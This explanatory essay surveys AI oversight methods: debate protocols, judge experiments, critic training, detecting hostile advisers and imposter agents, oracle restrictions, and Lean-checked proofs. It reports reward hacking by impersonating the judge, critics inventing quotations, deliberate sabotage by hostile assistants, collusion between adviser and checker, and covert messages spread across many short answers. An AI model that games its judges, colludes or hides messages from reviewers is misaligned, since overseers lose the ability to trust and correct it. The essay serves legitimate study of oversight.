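A real debater may fail to find the false step in a false argument, even though a perfect debater always could. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two enormous primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is itself prime. It divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, so both debaters know that at least one range contains a factor. But neither can tell which range, because that would require finding a factor.

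A careful judge could run the quick test too, so this trick should fail. Most arguments about medicine have no such test. Suppose the case for the cancer protein has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. The critic may have good reason to doubt the conclusion, perhaps because similar proteins have failed, but not know which step is wrong. If it challenges a step at random, it will pick a true one 999 times out of 1,000. The judge then sees a critic that cannot name a mistake, just as the judge would if all 1,000 steps were true.

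*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) offers a solution in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. That gives up the main advantage of following a single line of argument.

### Asking for probabilities

Prover–estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, does not require the critic to find the mistake. One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each of them is true. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim in turn. They continue until the claim is small enough for a human to judge. The prover gains points if it was right about the direction of the error and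 loses points if wrong, in proportion to the size of the error.

Suppose the prover divides its 1,000-step argument into ten parts, then divides one part into ten, and so on. Neither system knows where the mistake is. The estimator gives each of the first ten parts a 90 per cent chance of being true, each of the next ten 99 per cent, and each single step 99.9 per cent. If the prover says the 99.9 per cent figure is too low, it will be right 999 times in 1,000 and gain 0.001 points each time. The one time it is wrong, it will lose 0.999 points, so on average it gains nothing. If the estimator instead gave a true step only a 50 per cent chance, an honest prover could pursue that step until a human confirmed it, and gain half a point. Later rounds count for more, so an honest prover can make up for points it lost earlier.

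The method has two main requirements. An honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim in its argument, and the argument must be stable. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability of

ρ × ε

of changing, where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a fairly small number. Suppose a conclusion is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4 per cent chance of changing, even if the errors occur together.

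If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, the method will tend to reject it, which is the safer mistake. The estimator may need far more computing power than the prover, and the proven upper bound on its computation grows exponentially with the number of parts in each round. The guarantee applies only on average over many questions, so it does not protect the committee in every case. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which three of its authors later found and corrected.

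*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that the same three researchers later designed with Brown-Cohen. The critic can win the debate by showing that the argument depends too heavily on a few claims, or it can choose one claim to dispute. Suppose an adviser says that two-thirds of 99 papers support its conclusion, when most do not. A critic that picks one of those 66 papers at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the adviser instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support it, the critic can object that a single error would overturn the majority.

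This method works on each question separately, and honesty is each system's best strategy whatever the other does. Over d levels of argument, the chance of catching a lie in one debate is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 debates would catch a lie 95 per cent of the time. Reading everything would mean checking 99³, or 970,299, claims. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do fundamentally better if it can only ask a human separate questions and use the answers.

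This is a serious limitation for safety reviews. The claim that the protein has none of 100 possible harmful effects is false if even one is real, so ρ is 100. A random challenge would then have only a 1 in 100 chance of finding the harm. These debates are better suited to claims with plenty of overlapping evidence, such as the claim that the protein shrinks tumours, than to claims that nothing will go wrong.

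### Debate in experiments

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer are in a similar position to this judge. In experiments where the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges have been less accurate with consultancy than with debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) warns that this setup can make consultancy look weaker than it is, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not otherwise give.

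In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with questions about stories that the AI debaters could read and the judges could not. After a debate, AI judges were right 76 per cent of the time and human judges 88 per cent, compared with 48 and 60 per cent without any help. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges on a range of problems, including some where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. On those problems, judges were not consistently more accurate after a debate than when they answered alone. A superintelligent adviser would know a great deal that its reviewers do not, but it might have no text to quote that they could trust.

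In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 10 scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words each. Before and after reading the debate, judges chose which statement they believed. The experiments with people produced 507 judgements.

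| Judge and procedure | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Human, one consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Human, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Human groups, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Human groups, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for individual people is statistically significant, but they were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. The nine-point difference in final accuracy between the debate and consultancy groups could easily be due to chance, because the percentages imply only about 92 people in the first group and 80 in the second. A committee might do better by acting only on confident verdicts. When Carro and colleagues combined the debate and discussion groups, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts after the debate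 were right, compared with 74 per cent of those from people who were at least 75 per cent confident.

People gained nothing further by discussing the debate with one another, and discussion could make AI judges worse. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one only 8.6 per cent. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent. A committee with several AI judges should therefore use different models.

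According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong. The format may matter too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a procedure in which two systems try to settle their disagreement step by step. The procedure did 6.3 per cent better than debate for the weakest judges and about 3 per cent worse for stronger ones, though the comparison used only one pair of models.

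### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues intended debate mainly as a way to train AI systems, so that people could later use the answers without holding a debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, using a weaker model as the judge. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the model also learned to write critiques, and earned points for them when the judge rejected the solution.

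Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Its scores kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level as training continued. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent without a critic and reached 77.3 per cent when the model was trained with the correct answers, so the critic closed about 45 per cent of that gap.

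The critic also learned to fool the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but left less room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the question. Letting the first system reply to the critique made the judge more reliable, though both sides used bold type, capital letters and accusations.

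A critic trained to win also searches for whatever the judge finds persuasive, so adding one does not remove the danger of advice tuned for approval. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but the critic improved only slowly. All of these experiments were in mathematics, where every problem has a right answer. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense on subjective questions.

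### A wider skill gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) measures how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between an overseer and the system it oversees. It gives both Elo ratings, like those of chess players, and estimates how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, which is about the gap between the first Deception Chess player and the program.

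| Task | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate did much better than the other tasks, but it still failed almost half the time, and success rates fell further for stronger systems. The estimates come from language models playing simple games, so they are only a rough guide to a superintelligent adviser.

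They also assume that people can divide the gap into steps. A trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted system for the next step. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If ten steps each have an independent 95 per cent chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 60 per cent.

### Looking for the bad adviser

An AI system could try to judge the adviser instead of the advice. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used records of 25 trivia teams, each with three people and an AI assistant. The assistant helped for 10 rounds, then spent the next 15 trying to make the team lose. Language models read each team's conversations and choices, along with data on how much the members trusted one another, and had to decide whether the assistant was hostile. The models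 did not see the questions, and the paper is inconsistent about whether they saw the correct answers. Seeing the answers would have made the task much easier.

When the models could read 10 rounds at once, o3 was right 82.0 per cent of the time and GPT-4.1 81.2 per cent, while GPT-4o did no better than guessing. With only one round, every model without special training judged the assistant helpful every time. These are old models, and current ones may do better. But the assistant was not trying to fool an AI observer, and a hostile adviser would be.

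The results also look more useful than they would be in practice because half of the 10-round samples were hostile. If only 1 adviser in 100 were hostile, and a detector were right 82 per cent of the time about both hostile and non-hostile advisers, only about 1 in 23 of its accusations would be correct.

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studied teams of four AI agents that discussed and voted on chess moves. In some games, one agent argued for bad moves, using tactics that the researchers had refined to do as much damage as possible without being caught. The table gives the team's median advantage at the end of 20 games, in hundredths of a pawn.

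| | No imposter | One imposter |
|---|---|---|
| Agents not warned | +198 | −284.5 |
| Agents warned that there might be one | +46.5 | +145 |

The warning helped a great deal when there was an imposter, but when there was none, it made honest agents accuse one another and sometimes themselves. Le Mercier and colleagues conclude that teams should not look for their own imposters. However, if the medians are treated as averages, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of an imposter is above about 26 per cent.

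A separate detector model that watched the discussion and expelled suspects did better, at +262. The comparison somewhat favours expulsion, because the imposter was the same agent throughout those games but could change every turn in the others. Giving the agents the detector's assessment without expelling anyone could do harm. When it reported in ordinary games that no teammate looked suspicious, agents who had correctly disagreed with the majority gave in 85 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent without the report. The detector had also learned from many labelled examples of earlier imposters, and a health ministry would have no such examples of trojan advice from a superintelligent system.

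### Could the adviser and the checker work together?

In claims 34 and 35 of the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate against the people who set them to check each other's work.

Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that if the systems care only about winning debates, no bargain can benefit both, because one side's gain is the other's loss. They said the same holds over a series of debates, in which the systems might otherwise trade favours. The argument is sound, but it doesn't apply if the systems also want something outside the debate, because both could then gain from getting a harmful plan approved.

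Training might discourage such cooperation. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told one system to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion. The reward for winning gradually overrode the instruction to give wrong answers, and accuracy rose to about its usual peak, although the critic kept inventing errors. The researchers call this a mild test, since an instruction is probably easier to override than a learned goal.

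People could also use a checker that is too weak to make such a bargain. Yudkowsky's argument concerns systems that can reason reliably about each other's code, which he thinks human-level systems could not do. But a weaker checker would miss more flaws, as the falling success rates in Engels's study suggest.

### What people still have to judge

To decide how far to trust the checker, the committee could plant 50 known flaws in otherwise sound plans and count how many the checker reports. If it reports 45, its true success rate on flaws of that kind is probably between about 78 and 97 per cent. But people can plant only flaws that they understand, and a checker that was working with the adviser might report every planted flaw but none of the adviser's own.

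People also have to judge the end of the debate, and like the novice in Deception Chess, they may be unable to follow it. Some arguments never reach a fact that anyone can check. Irving and colleagues observe that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. The systems might agree about all the cancer protein's effects in the first five years and disagree only about whether it will damage the heart after fifteen. Laboratory tests can't settle that in three months. Nor can a debate tell the committee how much risk of heart failure a cancer patient should accept. The committee would at least know what it was uncertain about, and could limit the treatment to patients who are unlikely to live fifteen years without it.

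## Can the adviser be restricted to answers that are safe to use?

So far the committee has let the adviser give any answer and then looked for faults. It could instead decide in advance what kinds of answer it will accept. Every such restriction blocks some ways of doing harm, but also some of the help the adviser could give.

### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a counterfactual oracle, which gains nothing by influencing its readers. Suppose the health ministry asks how many flu patients will need a hospital bed in January. Once the oracle has answered, a random device hides the answer with a small probability, say 1 in 100. Nobody ever reads a hidden answer. A program stores it until the end of January, then compares it with the true number and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If the answer isn't hidden, people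 switch the oracle off with a reward of zero and only then read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the oracle's answer and F is the true number. I is 1 if the device hid the answer and 0 if it did not. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is highest on average when the forecast is honest. Readers can react to an answer only when I is 0, and then the reward is zero whatever they do. The oracle therefore does best by forecasting what will happen if nobody reads its answer.

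In the earlier bank run example, an oracle scored on its published forecasts did best by announcing that a run was certain. If nobody reads the forecast, it can't cause a panic. If the chance of a run is then 10 per cent, forecasting a certain run gives an average squared error of 0.90, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10 per cent.

The drawback is that the forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When investors saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would therefore earn 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. An investor would mind this, but a ministry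 planning for flu may not, since it wants to know how bad January will be if it does nothing.

The method also works only for questions that a program can score without anyone acting on the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment when the answer is hidden, so the ministry has to be willing to run the trial without the oracle's opinion. A request to design a new protein fits even less well, because somebody would have to make the protein to score it, and the hidden answer would then affect the world. An answer about heart damage that takes twenty years to appear could not be scored until then.

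People must also accept the loss of the hidden answers. If the ministry put the same question to a second oracle whenever an answer was hidden, the first oracle might predict this and forecast a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. The oracle also learns slowly, because only hidden answers train it. If it needs 1,000 of them and the device hides 1 in 100, it has to answer about 100,000 questions.

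All this assumes that the system is pursuing the reward and cannot tamper with the program that awards it. If training has given the system some other aim, such as getting a particular protein produced, the rule offers no protection. The system could write trojan advice every time, and people would read 99 per cent of it.

### Choosing from a fixed list

The committee could also write down 1,000 possible answers and let the adviser pick one. A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so a choice among 1,000 carries at most about 10. A 1,000-word essay carries several thousand bits, even when compressed. Ten bits are too few to contain flattery, forty supporting facts or a program with a second function.

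Armstrong and O'Rourke call an adviser restricted in this way a low-bandwidth oracle. They suggest either limiting it to a list of answers that people have good reason to think safe, or estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. The second method is hard to apply because the danger depends on the question. If a government asks which of two cities to evacuate before a flood, the answer needs only one bit, and a wrong answer could kill a great many people.

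A hostile adviser that can only pick a number from a list of 1,000 proteins can still do terrible harm if one of the proteins destroys the heart. But the size of the list limits the risk. Suppose researchers draw the 1,000 candidates from a source in which one in a million is a disaster. The adviser can choose a disaster only if the list contains one, and the chance of that is at most 1 in 1,000. More generally, letting the adviser choose among N candidates makes a disaster at most N times as likely as picking one at random. This is reassuring only if disasters are rare in the source. If one candidate in 1,000 is a disaster, a list of 1,000 will contain at least one about 63 per cent of the time.

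People have to write the list, so it contains only things that somebody has already thought of. But they can ask questions that don't suit the counterfactual oracle, because they can act on the answer and score the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which of several research projects to fund. The funder pays for the oracle's choice and for another project picked at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow the comparison to be entirely subjective, which seems too permissive, because rewarding the oracle for impressing the judges favors projects that look impressive. The ministry would do better to compare survival rates.

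Many short answers can also carry a lot of information together. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle has more chance to pass on a secret message if people ask it more questions or let it give a probability to three significant figures. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different sequences. A user could extract a whole computer program by repeatedly asking whether its next binary digit is 1.

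For this reason Armstrong and O'Rourke want the oracle's reward to depend only on its current answer, so that it has no motive to plan a series of answers. Using several oracles does not solve the problem. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half is one of 32 safe messages, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations. If both oracles would gain from a dangerous combination, each could supply its half. The arrangement is safe only if people can verify and reward the first half before they run the second oracle.

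### Proofs that a computer can check

A mathematical proof from the adviser can be any length, because a computer can check it. A proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is code that spells out every definition and step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

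The reader then doesn't have to trust the adviser or follow its argument, but still has to check that the formal statement means what people wanted. Suppose the ministry asks for a proof that a program for calculating doses never exceeds the safe limit. The formal statement might cover only patients who weigh between 50 and 100 kilograms, which leaves out most children. Or it might contain two conditions that no patient can meet at once, so the theorem would be true but apply to nobody. The kernel would accept a proof of either statement. The safest course is for people to write the statement themselves before they consult the adviser.

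Mathematicians followed a procedure much like this in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same statement, and several independent checkers then accepted the proof.

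Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the communities ran their checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. That precaution would matter a great deal with a hostile adviser, because a Lean file is a program and could attack the computer checking it.

### The 722 manuscripts

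On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean proof. It also reports that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

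OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that an internal audit found the error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The withdrawal rate of 0.4 per cent (3 of 722) is a poor estimate of how many papers are wrong, since nobody could have read most of them in a day.

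*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes an AI checker that Liu and collaborators developed and tried on 11 of OpenAI's preprints. The checker found mistakes in all 11 that OpenAI's own model had overlooked. However, the checker's developers reported this result themselves, and the 11 preprints may not be typical of the rest. A proof that contains a mistake can also reach a true conclusion.

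Outside confirmation has come slowly. At the end of November, Infobae reported only expectations, not a count of confirmed results. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. More than half of the results have no Lean proof, and he was most concerned about those.

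One of the most important results is better supported. It is that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the primes are spaced, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick, and that somebody outside OpenAI has repeated the check. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis also implies the result, because the hypothesis puts the real part of all the relevant zeros at exactly 1/2. So two companies' systems have reached the same conclusion by separate proofs.

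A valid Lean proof doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They asked a chatbot to turn a faulty proof that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1

into Lean. The faulty proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 when x is 0. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The chatbot produced a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, so the theorem passed although the written argument was wrong.

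Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a proof about fluid-flow equations that OpenAI had released in September, before the 722 manuscripts. In one step, the written proof gave a stronger estimate than the Lean code had proved. They accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But anyone who uses an intermediate step from the written proof may be relying on a claim the kernel never checked. A hostile adviser could exploit this by attaching a perfect certificate to a report and putting the harmful recommendation in the text.

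### Following only advice that people understand

A simpler restriction is to act only on advice one understands. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* suggests that experiments might show this to be a player's best policy with an oracle they can't trust. A friendly oracle would adapt to this policy. Suppose a person wants to find the input that maximizes a function, but can calculate the function's value for only some inputs. The oracle would search only those inputs, so the person would get the best answer they could check but miss any better one.

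Such a restriction would still allow plenty of valuable advice. Cholera kills mainly through dehydration, and in the 1960s doctors learned to treat it with a drink of water, sugar and salt in the right proportions. The treatment has since saved tens of millions of lives. An adviser could have described it to a doctor in 1950 in one sentence, and the doctor could have seen within days whether patients recovered.

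In mathematics, the rule would already exclude important results. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a mathematician describing a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have sent it "straight into the bin". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would also fail the rule. In ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, the mathematician Daniel Litt considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, that still depends on thirteen hypotheses it does not fully prove.

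Five physicists faced the same choice when OpenAI asked them to assess a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they checked that the Lean statement matched the problem and said they were satisfied. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written version. Their decision was reasonable because people need to understand only the claim when a machine has checked the argument. The cancer committee has no such machine, so it has to understand the argument too.

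Understanding is also less protection than it seems, as the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer showed. People often believe they understand an explanation when they have only found it easy to read. A comprehension audit could test this by switching off the adviser and asking the committee's members to predict how changing one part of the protein will affect laboratory results.

Reviewers can sometimes relax the rule for an adviser that has proved its goodwill, as a game in the chess paper shows. A player opens two of many doors, one after the other, and an oracle suggests a door each time. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. A friendly oracle will point to the great prize first. A hostile one never would, because misleading the player about the second door could not make up for giving away the great prize. A player who finds the great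 prize can therefore trust the next suggestion.

Suppose the game also has a trap that goes off only if the player opens its door second, and that does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would gladly give away the prize to gain the player's trust, so finding the prize doesn't show that the oracle can be trusted. A committee is in the same position whenever the next plan could do much more harm than the earlier ones did good.

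### How much use is left

Tighter restrictions reduce what the adviser can add to what people could do alone, but there is a good case that it would still be useful enough. In the earlier example with 1,000 treatments, a committee whose errors were three times as large as the real differences between treatments chose one worth only about 1.0 on average. An honest adviser that could see each treatment's true value would pick one worth about 3.2. Identifying that treatment takes only ten bits, so ten bits of advice with no explanation could more than triple the committee's benefit.

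Proofs can contain entirely new ideas, some of which may be useful outside mathematics. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in late November OpenAI published a faster method for the Fourier transform and formalised its main claims in Lean. Mobile phones and medical scanners perform this calculation constantly. The new method reduces the number of steps for n data points from about n log n to about n √(log n). For a million points, that would cut the steps by a factor of about 4.5 if nothing else changed, though Root.cz cautions that the practical benefit depends on how well the method runs on real hardware. Engineers could use such a method without understanding why it works.

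The case against is that the restrictions exclude most of what people would want from a superintelligent adviser. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds, so specifying a new one with 300 links takes

300 × log₂ 20 ≈ 1,300 bits.

A 10-bit channel can't carry the design of a therapeutic protein, no theorem states that a protein is safe in the human body, and a counterfactual oracle's answer would not be scored for twenty years. The same problems arise with advice on a tax reform or a new kind of institution. If a neighbouring country accepted unrestricted advice and cured its patients first, a ministry that kept to the restrictions would also come under pressure to loosen them.

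Restricted advice is well suited to the many questions that people can state exactly or answer from a list, but it offers little when people need the adviser to think of something new and cannot say precisely what would count as success.

The ministry could try to recover some of what it has lost by asking repeated questions. Researchers could make 1,000 variants of a protein, let the adviser choose one, test it, then make 1,000 variants of that one, and repeat. About 130 such choices carry as much information as an entirely new protein. If each test took a year, the work would take 130 years. If the ministry skipped the tests and asked all 130 questions in an afternoon, the adviser could in effect design the protein itself, and the committee would have to review it like any other plan.
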